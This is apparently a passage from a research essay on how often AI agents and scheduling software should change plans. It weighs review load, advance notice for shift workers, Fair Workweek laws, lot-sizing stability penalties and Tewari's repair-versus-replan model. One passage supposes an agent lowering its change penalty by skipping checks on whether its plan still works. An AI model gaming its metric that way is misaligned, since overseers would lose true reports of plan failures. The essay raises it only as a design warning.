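Larger revisions usually take longer to review, but not in proportion to their size. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to open a revision and remember what the plan was for, and 10 seconds to check each changed step. Ten one-step revisions then take 300 seconds to review, while one ten-step revision takes 120. Combining revisions saves time, and some changes may cancel out before anyone reads them. But the agent has to hold the first change until the last one is ready, so people hear about it later and have less notice.

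A low review load can mean that people are approving plans without checking them. When prompts arrive every 30 seconds and each needs ten seconds of review, a busy person may spend only two seconds on each, which cuts the load from 33% to 7%.

### One operator, several unmanned vehicles

Researchers at MIT tested the three intervals in the table on people supervising a simulated team of unmanned vehicles. The vehicles searched an area for hidden targets, tracked those they found and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles could swap tasks among themselves, but the operator chose which tasks went on their list. The operator also identified targets from images, answered messages and approved every weapon launch.

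The planning software could produce a new schedule within seconds. When it rated a new schedule above the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The operator could open a screen that compared the two schedules, then accept the new one, reject it or try to improve it. The operator could also ask for a new schedule at any time.

The first experiment in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) prompted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts kept operators busier and lowered the performance of the whole system.

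Operators created some of the extra work themselves. Cummings and colleagues found that operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly requested their own schedules increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that operators who cooperated with the planner did better and had less to do. The planner frustrated about 35% of participants. Some couldn't tell what it was doing, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". A person who disagrees with the planner's aims is likely to find fault with each new schedule, even if new schedules are rare.

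The second experiment, in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), added a dial that let operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 each completed three 15-minute sessions, one starting at each of the original intervals. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions (62%).

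| | Started at 30 seconds | Started at 45 seconds | Started at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Median of the average intervals chosen | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Mean of the average intervals chosen | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |

The averages leave out ten sessions in which operators turned the prompts off at some point. Operators tended to stay near the setting they were given, so whoever chooses an agent's default interval largely decides how often it interrupts people, even if those people can change the interval. The 120-second setting was the least popular, and 21 of the 29 operators changed it. Clare and colleagues suggest that people were bored, since operators in the first experiment had also been unwilling to wait two minutes.

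With the dial, workload evened out across starting intervals. Operators were busy for about the same share of the time and rated their workload about the same. Performance still differed. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, while those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. The area operators searched did not differ significantly.

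It is not clear why starting at 30 seconds did harm. Operators opened the comparison screen about as often in all three conditions, and the average interval they chose did not correlate significantly with performance. The alerts may have broken operators' concentration even when they didn't respond. The researchers judged the scenarios used in the sessions similar in difficulty, but differences between the scenarios may still explain part of the result.

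The best rate also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a separate report on the adjustable dial by Maere, Clare and Cummings, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. It would also be risky to stop consulting the operator. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, found that human guidance improved performance by up to 50% with the same kind of planner, though it made little difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

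These experiments varied how often the software asked people to look at a new schedule, but not how much the schedule had changed. An operator might cope easily with a prompt every 45 seconds if one vehicle changes course each time, but be unable to cope if every vehicle gets a new task. The results therefore support a limit on interruptions in this kind of work, but not on churn, which also depends on the size of each revision. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show what happens after a full day of prompts.

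Designers can reduce interruptions by setting a minimum interval between them, or by giving the planner better criteria for when to consult the user. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a navigation system in which the user chooses a balance between speed, stealth and fuel, and the robot plans a path to match. The robot can consult the user at regular intervals, when its path no longer matches that balance, or when a better path runs a different way round the obstacles. The user can also stop it at any time. A timer may interrupt the user to compare two nearly identical paths, whereas the other two triggers give the user a meaningful choice.

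### When software sets the shifts

Many shop and restaurant employees work hours that software sets and managers revise, so these workplaces are good places to study advance notice. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 survey of hourly workers in the United States, in which 40% learned their schedule a week or less in advance and 28% learned it three days or less in advance.

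Williams and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at Gap, a clothing chain. Gap's head office gave each store a weekly budget of working hours based on its sales forecast. A program assigned those hours to employees who had said they were available. It built each week's schedule from scratch, and managers complained that they couldn't copy a good schedule from one week to the next. Employees could usually rule out times when they couldn't work, but had much less control over the shifts they were given.

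The experiment covered 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them and kept the other three, which had helped develop the changes, in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and nine control stores. Shortly before the experiment began, Gap told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started. Because both groups had the same notice, the experiment did not test the effect of notice.

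It tested five further changes in the treatment stores:

- Employees could swap shifts through a phone app without involving a manager.
- Managers tried to use the same starting and finishing times every day.
- They also tried to give each person similar shifts from week to week.
- Some part-time employees got a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Stores that seemed short of staff at certain times got extra hours.

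The changes made schedules slightly steadier. Actual starting or finishing times differed from the published schedule by at least 15 minutes in 41% of shifts, compared with 46% in weeks without the changes. Nearly all of the improvement was in finishing times. These figures include adjustments that employees requested, so they measure how well the schedule predicted the hours people worked, not how often managers imposed changes.

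The app also recorded how hard it was to rearrange a shift as the date approached:

| When someone posted the shift | Share that a colleague picked up |
|---|---|
| At least a week before | 72% |
| One to three days before | About half |
| Less than 24 hours before | 30% |

When nobody took a shift, 71% of the employees surveyed said they had worked it themselves. The figures probably overstate the effect of time alone, since people may post unpopular shifts later, and weekend closing shifts were harder to fill. But they show that notice helps partly by giving people a chance to find somebody else. An agent that gives a nurse a week's notice of a shift change leaves the nurse more colleagues to ask than one that makes the change the night before.

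The steadier schedules also seem to have improved sleep. According to WorkLife Law's *Stable Scheduling Health Outcomes* (2019), employees' ratings of their own sleep quality rose by 6–8% on average. Evidence of lower stress was mixed.

### Two days' warning and none

*Call to Duty* (Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of notice. It analysed 1.4 million transactions from 25 restaurants in one chain. The restaurants published shifts a week ahead, but managers could add a shift later, mostly with two days' notice, or ask someone already at work to stay on.

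The researchers compared customers' bills under each arrangement, allowing for differences such as the server's usual sales, tiredness and the number of people at the table. Managers are more likely to ask for help when a restaurant is busy, so the researchers also used a statistical method intended to remove that effect. According to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, written by one of the researchers, bills on shifts added with about two days' notice were no different on average from bills on regular shifts. When servers stayed on with no notice, bills were 4.4% smaller, because they made less effort to suggest extra or more expensive items.

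Two days' warning may have been enough for servers to adjust, but pay is another possible explanation. The added shifts averaged six hours and the extensions two and a half, so someone who wants more hours may welcome a whole extra shift but resent a short extension that ruins the evening. Servers with strong sales records sold 4.3% more than usual on the added shifts, while weaker ones sold 1.9% less. The study also did not measure the trouble that servers had at home, so a server who paid for emergency childcare and then sold as much as usual would appear unaffected.

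### Short notice and sleep

The Shift Project has surveyed employees of large US shops and restaurants since 2016. Its *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, based on work by Schneider and Harknett, describes unstable schedules as a strong predictor of distress, poor sleep and unhappiness. Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) studied over 16,000 workers in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* and linked unpredictable schedules to difficulty falling asleep, waking in the night and waking up tired.

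Park, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers*, studied how the risk of a sleep disorder varies with the length of notice people get of a schedule change. They used surveys of about 32,000 employees in Korea and 22,500 in Europe whose employers set their hours, and identified probable disorders from three questions about sleep. The table shows the odds of a disorder relative to people who had several weeks' notice or no changes.

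| Usual notice of a change | Korea | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Several days | 1.6 times the odds | 1.1 times |
| The day before | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| The same day | Over 3.2 times | About 2.2 times |

Odds are the number of people with a disorder divided by the number without, so these ratios are somewhat larger than the ratios of the percentages. In Europe, for example, 32% of people with a day's notice or less had a sleep disorder, compared with 21% of everyone else.

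The risk rose with each step towards shorter notice in both surveys, and the researchers adjusted for age, occupation, long hours and shift work. But each survey questioned people only once. Jobs that give little notice may be worse in other ways that disturb sleep, and people who sleep badly may end up in such jobs. The comparison group also combines people who had weeks of notice with people whose schedules never changed, so the results can't separate the benefit of early notice from the benefit of having no changes.

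### Laws that require two weeks' notice

New laws allow a better test, because they change how much notice people receive without moving them to different jobs. In 2017 Seattle began requiring large shops and restaurants to give workers two weeks' notice of their schedules. In *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin surveyed Seattle workers before and after the law took effect, along with workers in similar cities without such a law.

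Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reports samples of 1,942 surveys from Seattle and 15,747 from elsewhere. The law raised the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice by 11 percentage points. The share with on-call shifts fell by seven points, and the share who closed a store at night and opened it the next morning fell by six. Harknett and colleagues also found improvements in happiness, sleep and economic security, but no effect on psychological distress.

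This is stronger evidence that unstable hours do harm than a single survey would be, but it still relies on workers' own reports and on the other cities being a fair comparison. The law also restricted several practices at once, so the better sleep may have come partly from longer rests between shifts.

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is a larger evaluation, covering laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia. It uses surveys of 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large companies between 2017 and 2023 to compare the change among workers protected by these laws with the change among workers in places without such a law. This method subtracts any improvement in notice that happened everywhere for some other reason.

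| | Share of workers before the laws | Effect of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | Up 13 points |
| Closed and then opened with under 11 hours off | 45% | Down 8 points |
| Employer changed the time or length of a shift | 65% | Down 6 points |
| Employer cancelled a shift | 15% | No clear effect |
| On-call shift | 24% | No clear effect |

All rows except the first refer to the previous month. The laws helped, but many workers still didn't get what the laws required. Adding 13 points to the original 45% gives 58%, which would leave about two in five workers with less than two weeks' notice. The smaller fall in last-minute changes also shows that early publication doesn't guarantee stability. An employer can publish a schedule two weeks ahead and then revise it several times, in which case the first version gives people little useful notice.

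Results varied widely between places. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by about 25 percentage points in New York City and five in Philadelphia. Schneider and colleagues suspect that enforcement explains much of the difference, since New York has won the largest settlements from employers. They had no direct measure of enforcement, however. In Chicago, where the law took effect early in the pandemic, last-minute changes and cancellations rose slightly.

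The researchers recruited workers through Facebook and Instagram ads, and about 1.1% of people who saw an ad completed the survey. The workers who answered may not represent the rest, although the survey's figures for wages and schedules were close to those from government surveys.

By June 2026, ten places had passed such laws. Besides the five in the study, they were Los Angeles, San Francisco, Emeryville and Berkeley in California, and Evanston in Illinois. The laws generally require two weeks' notice, extra pay for late changes, and limits on back-to-back closing and opening shifts. Employers must also offer spare hours to existing staff before hiring more part-time workers. Some rules are looser. New York City, for example, requires only 72 hours' notice for shop workers. According to Brookings, Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa and Tennessee forbid their cities to pass such laws.

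### What employers fear

Employers argue that they can't know two weeks ahead how many customers will come or which employees will be ill. They say that if they lose the freedom to adjust, some will go bankrupt and jobs will disappear.

Customer demand explains less of the instability than this argument suggests. At Gap, changes in the number of visitors accounted for only 30% of the variation in stores' weekly working hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on their own head office, which sent inaccurate information about deliveries, changed promotions at the last minute and arranged visits by senior staff. If head office had made these decisions earlier, employees would have had more notice, even without better forecasts of demand. Similarly, an agent that learns about a deadline on Monday but doesn't revise the plan until Thursday could give people more notice by revising it sooner.

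Publishing schedules two weeks ahead also proved workable for most Gap managers, despite their early worries. Stores published nearly 90% of schedules on time in the first three quarters of 2016. But some managers struggled, and Gap shortened the requirement to ten days when the study ended.

Williams and colleagues reported that the experiment also benefited the business, with median sales up 7% in the treatment stores and sales per hour of work up 5%. The researchers' later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), reported a smaller increase in sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* puts it at 3.3%, with 1.8% less labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. Thirteen of the 19 treatment stores had received extra staff hours, so steadier schedules may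 not explain all of the gains. The treatment and control stores both had two weeks' notice, so the results don't show whether notice pays for itself.

Another fear is that employers will pass the cost of the laws on to their staff. Schneider and colleagues found no sign of lower wages or reduced benefits, and no clear change in weekly hours. They surveyed only people who had jobs, so they couldn't measure job losses. Other research they review found no overall effect on employment in New York City or Oregon, but one study of four laws found that more people were working part-time against their wishes. The researchers in that study had trouble identifying which workers the laws covered. Large job losses look unlikely on the evidence so far, but small effects on hours remain possible.

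In the restaurant study, shifts added two days ahead did not reduce average sales, so Brookings argues that lawmakers could require a few days' notice instead of two weeks. That might suit a server who wants the extra money, but it would be less help to one who has to book childcare a week ahead. Sales records would not show this difference.

### Choosing when to change

Some people want late changes. About half of part-time employees at Gap wanted more hours, and colleagues took almost a quarter of the shifts they picked up through the app within five minutes of posting. A shift that starts tomorrow is a nuisance if a manager imposes it, but may be welcome if the employee can ignore the offer. In the treatment stores, 75% of employees said they had some influence over which days they worked, compared with 66% in the control stores.

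People who can control the timing of changes still need sensible limits. The vehicle operators could slow the prompts down, but many left them at 30 seconds, the setting associated with the worst results. Gap's employees could offer a shift to colleagues at the last minute, but they usually had to work it themselves. People can use control only if they have time to think about it and a realistic alternative.

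The rate of change people can tolerate varies. The 45-second interval suited a fast simulation with moving targets, but would be far too short for an office calendar. Two weeks' notice is a legal standard for shifts, but no experiment has shown that harm begins when notice is shorter than that. In the sleep surveys, each increase in notice was associated with lower risk.

A designer can still set limits for a particular group. Suppose an agent manages the plan for a museum exhibition. The curator needs four minutes to review a revision and can spare 5% of an eight-hour day, or 24 minutes, so the agent can ask for up to six reviews a day. The technicians need two days to rearrange a shift, and the printer needs five days to move a job. A revision that the curator can review quickly could still reach the printer too late, so the agent has to check each limit separately. It could offer technicians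 an extra shift tomorrow if they can refuse without penalty and the exhibition can open even if they all refuse.

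## What a change of plan should cost

Limits on reviews and notice rule out changes that people can't follow. Many of the remaining changes still aren't worth the trouble, so an agent needs a way to weigh how much better a new plan is against the work of switching to it. Production researchers began doing this in 1979, when they added the cost of a change to the planner's other costs.

### Adding change to the bill

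In *Less Nervous MRP Systems*, Carlson, Jucker and Kropp charge the planner for every production run that the old schedule didn't include. The planner changes the schedule only if the change saves more on setups and storage than the charge. Because the charge only makes some setups more expensive, the Wagner–Whitin method still works.

In the earlier lot-sizing example, one order cost 160 + 2*x* and two orders cost 200 + *x*, where *x* was demand in the third period, so two orders became cheaper once *x* passed 40. Suppose the current schedule has one order and adding another carries a charge of 10. Two orders now cost 210 + *x*, so the planner keeps the single order until *x* passes 50. If the forecast goes from 39 to 41 and back, the plan stays the same. Keeping the old plan can lose the factory at most 10, the size of the charge.

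Cancelling a run or changing its size can also cost money. Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, include costs for both, as well as for new runs. If cancelling the second order in the example costs 5, a planner that already has two orders keeps both until *x* falls below 35. When *x* is between 35 and 50, the planner keeps its current plan, whether that has one order or two.

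Kazan and colleagues made near changes more expensive than distant ones. When a setup cost 40, adding a run in the current period cost 20, cancelling one cost 10, and changing its size cost 0.67 per unit. These charges fell steadily to zero by the eleventh period. The researchers then simulated 1,040 periods of planning with several methods:

- The original Wagner–Whitin method, which ignored the charges, nearly always had the lowest setup and storage costs. Once the researchers added the cost of its changes, it had the highest total every time.
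- Carlson, Jucker and Kropp's method also had reasonable setup and storage costs, but it paid heavily for cancelled and resized runs, which it had treated as free.

When the researchers multiplied the penalty for resizing by five, the penalty for changes more than doubled for both methods. An agent that is penalized for adding steps but not for moving them can make the same mistake.

Kazan and colleagues chose the charges themselves, and the poor totals of the method that ignored them partly reflect that choice. The simulation is more informative about how to respond to a charge. When forecasts stayed fixed and setups were expensive, a simple rule that focused on the next order did better than methods that considered the whole horizon. Minimising the cost of each plan, including its changes, therefore doesn't necessarily minimise the total cost of a long series of plans.

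Keeping a schedule stable can also add little or no delay. Wu, Storer and Chang (1993), in *One machine rescheduling heuristics with efficiency and stability as criteria*, rescheduled a machine after a disruption, trying both to finish the last job early and to keep changes in start times or job order small. They found much more stable schedules that finished at the same time or only slightly later. However, a machine can often do its jobs in several orders and finish the last one at the same time. If the measure counted every customer's wait, it would be harder to keep the schedule stable without a worse result.

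### A price, a cap or a curve

Baram and Tamir give an example that uses such a measure in *Reoptimization of the Minimum Total Flow-Time Scheduling Problem*. One machine has six jobs, lasting one to six hours, and does the shortest first. The factory then gets a second machine, and moving a job to it causes some disruption. The table shows the lowest possible sum of the six finishing times, which is the customers' total wait.

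| Jobs moved | Total wait | Saved by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 hours | – |
| 1 | 41 hours | 15 hours |
| 2 | 35 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 | 34 hours | 1 hour |

A planner can choose between these schedules in three ways:

- **Price.** The planner adds a charge for each move to the total wait and minimises the sum. If a move costs the equivalent of four hours, it moves two jobs.
- **Cap.** The planner minimises the total wait but may move only a fixed number of jobs.
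- **Curve.** The planner finds every schedule that can't be improved on one measure without making the other worse, and a manager chooses. Here, that means all four rows.

A cap limits disruption but doesn't discourage changes within the limit. With a cap of three, the planner would move a third job to save one hour, but with a cap of one, it wouldn't move a second job even to save a hundred hours. A penalty for each change avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't limit the total disruption if many changes each seem worthwhile.

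A fixed penalty per change can also miss good compromises. Suppose one change saves 6 hours and two changes save 16. One change beats none only if the penalty is below 6 hours, and beats two only if it is above 10. No penalty does both, so the planner jumps from no changes to two as the penalty falls below 8. A manager who wants a modest improvement with little disruption could get it by capping the number of changes at one. In *Generating all efficient solutions of a rescheduling problem on unrelated parallel machines*, Özlen and Azizoğlu (2009) call such compromises unsupported and develop a method that finds them along with the rest of the curve.

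The cap can apply to the loss of quality instead. *Rescheduling of identical parallel machines under machine eligibility constraints* (2003) describes a method that moves as few jobs as possible while keeping the total wait within a limit. This suits an agent whose user can say how much delay is acceptable but doesn't know how much trouble a change causes other people.

The full curve gives a manager the most information, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Özlen and Azizoğlu's method could handle up to 100 jobs on 12 machines. Showing people the curve at every disruption would also give them more to review. A designer could instead show them a few typical curves in advance and use their choices to set a penalty for changes or a cap on them.

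### When to keep the worse plan

Tewari applies a price to agents. After a disruption, an agent can repair its plan, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal and perhaps hand it to a person. The comparison between repairing and replanning uses these quantities:

- *V* is the value of the best plan still available, which the agent gets if it replans.
- Δ is the quality gap, meaning how much less the repaired plan is worth.
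- *c*ᵣ and *c*ₚ are the costs of working out a repair and a new plan.
- *n* is the number of steps in the old plan.
- *δ*ᵣ and *δ*ₚ are the amounts of change from repairing and replanning, as shares of the old plan's length.
- *σ* is the stability price, which the agent pays for every step it removes or adds.

Repairing is worth *V* − Δ − *c*ᵣ − *σnδ*ᵣ, and replanning is worth *V* − *c*ₚ − *σnδ*ₚ. If replanning would win without a stability price, the agent should still keep the worse repaired plan when

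*σ* ≥ (Δ + *c*ᵣ − *c*ₚ) / (*n*(*δ*ₚ − *δ*ᵣ))

The top of the fraction is what the agent loses by repairing, and the bottom is how many changes it avoids.

Tewari's baseline is a 30-step plan worth 40 units. Replanning costs 3 and always changes the plan by 80% of its length. The other quantities depend on the damage, which is the share of steps the agent has to recheck. When the damage is 0.5, the quality gap is 2.83, the repair costs 2.61, and it changes the plan by 12.5% of its length. The threshold is therefore

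(2.83 + 2.61 − 3) / (30 × 0.675) ≈ 0.12 per changed step

If replanning is free, the threshold rises to about 0.27. If one unit is an hour of someone's time, the agent should keep the repaired plan when each change would cost other people more than about 7 minutes, or 16 minutes if replanning is free. The same formulas give thresholds for other amounts of damage:

| Damage | Lowest price that favours repair | If replanning is free |
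|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

At the baseline cost of replanning, an agent never replans if the penalty per change is above 0.67, however badly its plan has failed. A high penalty can also make the agent hand the task to a person. Suppose handing it over is worth 30 units. With a penalty of 0.4 and damage of 0.75, repairing the plan is worth about 28.3 units and replanning about 27.4, so the agent should hand the task over. Whoever sets the penalty should therefore also consider how much work the agent will return to people.

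Some costs don't depend on the size of the change, such as the time an approver needs to open a revision and remember what the plan was for. These fixed costs don't affect the choice between repairing the plan and replanning, because the approver has to open a revision either way. They matter only when the agent could also leave the plan alone or abandon it.

The agent also has to know how bad the damage is, and finding out takes time. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.5, and changing plans carries no penalty. Without checking, the agent should replan. If it checks, half the time it will find that a repair is better by 0.86 units, so checking is worth up to 0.43 units. If the damage were either 0.5 or 0.75, the agent would replan in both cases, so checking would be a waste.

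All these numbers are illustrations from a theoretical paper. Tewari, who works at the AI-focused investment firm Omega Venture Partners, tested the formulas on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no errors. This shows that the algebra is right, but not that the model describes real agents. Tewari loosely compares the model's predictions with results from Fox and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues, but doesn't fit the model to any data.

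### Why plans in a single chain are fragile

Under Tewari's formula for how far a failure spreads, one failed step in a single chain of 12 affects 6.5 steps on average, or 54% of the plan. If the 12 steps instead form three separate chains of four, the average is 2.5 steps, or 21%.

This difference can decide whether the agent keeps its plan. With Tewari's baseline costs and no stability price, replanning becomes the better choice when the damage exceeds about 32% of the plan, or just under four of the 12 steps. In the single chain, a failure at any of the first nine steps affects at least four steps, so the agent replans. In the three chains, the agent replans only if the first step of a chain fails.

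Dividing a plan into independent parts therefore protects people from changes without a penalty or cap on them. An agent organising a conference could arrange the catering, the speakers' travel and the printing separately, so that a cancelled flight doesn't affect the menu. But some parts have to depend on others, since nobody can print a programme before the speakers have confirmed.

### The cost of repeated repairs

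Each repair works around the old plan, and the workarounds can accumulate. A traveller whose agent has repaired a trip four times may have three hotels in one city and a route that crosses it twice a day. Tewari calls this burden patch debt and assumes that it grows with every repair and disappears when the agent makes a fresh plan.

Suppose a disruption occurs every week. Repairing the plan takes one hour, while making a fresh one takes five, including the time other people spend rearranging their work. Each repair since the last fresh plan also makes the plan take half an hour longer to follow every week. If the agent makes a fresh plan and then repairs it in each of the next three weeks, the disruptions take up 5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 hours, an average of 2.75 a week. Replanning every week takes 5 hours a week, and three-week and five-week cycles both average slightly more than 2.75. The agent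 should therefore repair the plan three times and then replan at the fourth disruption.

If making a fresh plan takes ten hours because more people depend on the old one, the best cycle lasts six weeks. So when replanning takes more time, people live with more heavily patched plans. Tewari proves that never replanning can be best if the burden of old repairs levels off early enough. In the model, an agent may also keep following a slightly outdated plan that it would not choose if it were starting afresh, because any revision would lose more than it gained.

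The closest evidence that the burden of repairs accumulates comes from programming. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements grew. The cost of each extension rose without a matching improvement in correctness, and code quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Better instructions gave the agents a cleaner start but didn't stop the decline. These agents were adding features to code, not repairing plans that people relied on, so the results support Tewari's assumption only by analogy. A repair can also reduce the burden if the agent tidies up the plan while making it.

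### Will agents revise at every disturbance?

Tewari's main argument for charging agents has two premises:

1. Making a new plan is becoming very cheap.
2. By the agent's own measure, a new plan is at least as good as the old one or a repair of it.

If both are true, an agent with no stability price will revise its plan at almost every disturbance. In the baseline model, this agent repairs its plan instead of replanning when damage is up to about 32%. That limit falls to about 6% if the replanning cost is 0.3 instead of 3, and if replanning is free, the agent always replans. It has no reason to hold back, because its measure leaves out what other people lose when the plan changes.

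Tewari offers no data for the first premise. It is plausible for computation, since full replanning took only about 1,000 tokens per trip in Yuan and colleagues' tests. But the total grows when agents plan often. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned to the goal with agents that planned only as far as they could see. Both succeeded about equally often, but the agents that planned to the goal needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had useful statistics about what they couldn't see.

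Losses from failed replanning can exceed the cost of computing. Suppose the computing is free but replanning fails one time in ten, and the agent then hands over a task worth 40 units for a result worth 20. Replanning then has an effective cost of 2 units on average. If repairs always succeed, an agent with no stability price should still repair damage of up to about 24%.

The second premise is true by definition in Tewari's model, where successful replanning always finds the best available plan. Experiments with real agents give mixed results. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on a survival game and on searching a network of hidden paths. The model did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the network, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most. In *PilotRL* (2025),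 an agent trained to update its plan at every step succeeded about 15% less often when it updated only every five steps. How often an agent should replan seems to depend on the task and the agent's training.

A new plan can also work better for the agent but be less familiar to people. When agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) revised their plans after exploring a website, they completed substantially more of their subgoals, but the share of written steps that exactly matched a human's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

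Even if new plans are no better on average, an agent may keep switching because its scores contain errors. *Eureka* (2026) proves this for agents that switch between two arrangements at a single threshold. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, small errors can make the agent switch at every step although nothing has changed. The agent can avoid this by requiring a higher score to switch than to stay. A penalty for each change does this automatically, as in the lot-sizing example, where the planner kept whichever plan it already had while demand was between 35 and 50.

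The conclusion also assumes that agents notice disturbances, and many don't. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the agents had received evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it excludes runs that succeeded because an agent noticed a problem and fixed it. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Most failures in that study came from actions that were impossible in the current situation, which the agents could have discovered by checking.

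Tewari's conclusion is therefore better as a warning about capable agents that monitor their surroundings than as a description of current agents. Agents that change plans for no reason can also miss good reasons to change them, and a penalty for changing plans addresses only the unnecessary changes. Designers should penalize an agent for changing the plan but not for checking whether it still works, because otherwise the agent could reduce its penalty by not checking.

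Agents can learn to respond to a penalty on planning. Paglieri and colleagues first tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned either every time or never. They then trained a smaller model with a penalty for the length of each plan it wrote. Higher penalties made it plan less without greatly reducing its performance. The penalty applied to writing a plan rather than changing one, so nobody has yet shown that a penalty for changing plans works the same way.

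### Whose costs does the price cover?

Engineers can measure what software loses when a plan changes. *CacheRoute* (2026) describes a system that sends language model requests to servers that have stored useful results from earlier requests. As demand shifted, recalculating the plan from scratch changed 92–98% of the assignments, often by moving work between equally suitable servers. Keeping the old plan reduced the reuse of stored results by an average of only one percentage point, while switching to the new one caused a temporary drop of 11 to 16 points as the servers rebuilt their stores. *CacheRoute* therefore recommends switching only when keeping the old plan would lose more reuse than switching. The comparison also depends on how long each drop lasts, since a 14-point drop for an hour loses as much as a one-point drop for 14 hours.

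The costs to people are harder to measure and vary more. Studies of review time and advance notice can help estimate some of them, but Tewari lets whoever deploys the agent decide how much a change should cost. That person may not have to rearrange their own work, which would give them a reason to set the cost too low.

A single price can be right on average and still lead the agent to the wrong change. Suppose an agent can fix its plan by changing three of its own database searches or by moving one nurse's shift. At ten minutes per change, the searches cost 30 minutes and the shift costs ten, so the agent moves the shift. But nobody else cares about the searches, and the nurse needs two hours to rearrange childcare. Özlen and Azizoğlu avoid this problem by giving every job its own cost for each machine it could move to. An agent could similarly use a separate price for each person and step,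 with higher prices for changes at short notice:

total charge = Σ *σ*ᵢ*D*ᵢ

Here *D*ᵢ is the amount of change to person *i*'s part of the plan, and *σ*ᵢ is what each unit of change costs that person.

Even accurate penalties don't make a plan fair, because adding them up lets one person's gain offset another's loss. In the example from Rener and colleagues, swapping two jobs cut the total delay from 20 hours to 14 but increased the longest delay from 10 hours to 12. An agent that minimized only the total would always make the swap, and if the same customer had the long job every time, that customer would always wait the longest. Combining a penalty on the total with a cap on each person's share would prevent this, though the agent would sometimes have to choose a plan with a higher total.

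## Rules for when a plan may change

To judge accurately how much a change will burden people, an agent needs to know how it affects each of them. Simple rules about when a plan may change need far less information. Researchers were testing such rules for factories by the 1980s, and engineers have begun to build them into robots and language-model agents.

### Five tests for a new plan

Each rule is a test that a new plan, *π*′, has to pass before it can replace the current plan, *π*.

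| Rule | The agent may adopt *π*′ only if |
|---|---|
| Frozen period | *π*′ changes no step due within the next *F* days |
| Fixed interval | a review is due, and reviews are *T* days apart |
| Minimum improvement | *V*(*π*′) − *V*(*π*) > *m*, where *V* scores both plans using current information |
| Waiting time | at least *W* hours have passed since the last revision |
| Contradiction | the agent has observed something whose probability is below *θ* if one of the plan's assumptions is true |

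A frozen period prevents last-minute changes. If the workshop that replans its next four weeks every Monday freezes the first two, each week's work can change once instead of three times, and suppliers always have at least two weeks' notice. With a horizon of *H* periods, freezing *F* of them cuts the number of possible changes from *H* − 1 to *H* − 1 − *F*. But the planner can still rewrite everything beyond the frozen period. Freezing also does harm when urgent news affects a frozen step, such as when a customer cancels an order and the factory makes it anyway.

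Revising a plan only at fixed intervals limits the number of revisions and lets some changes cancel out. However, new information waits half an interval on average before it can be included, and the rule doesn't limit the size of each revision. Greenwood's aerospace company sent its suppliers a new schedule only once a week, and the average change was still 21 weeks of demand.

Requiring a new plan to score better than the current one by a minimum margin stops an agent from switching between plans that are nearly as good as each other. The margin has to be larger than the errors in the scores. If two plans are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4*s*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 2.8*s* still allows a pointless switch in about 2.3% of reviews. An agent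 that reviews its plan every ten minutes of an eight-hour day would make about one such switch a day. Raising the margin to 4.2*s* cuts this to about one every three weeks. An agent therefore needs a wider margin if it reviews its plan more often.

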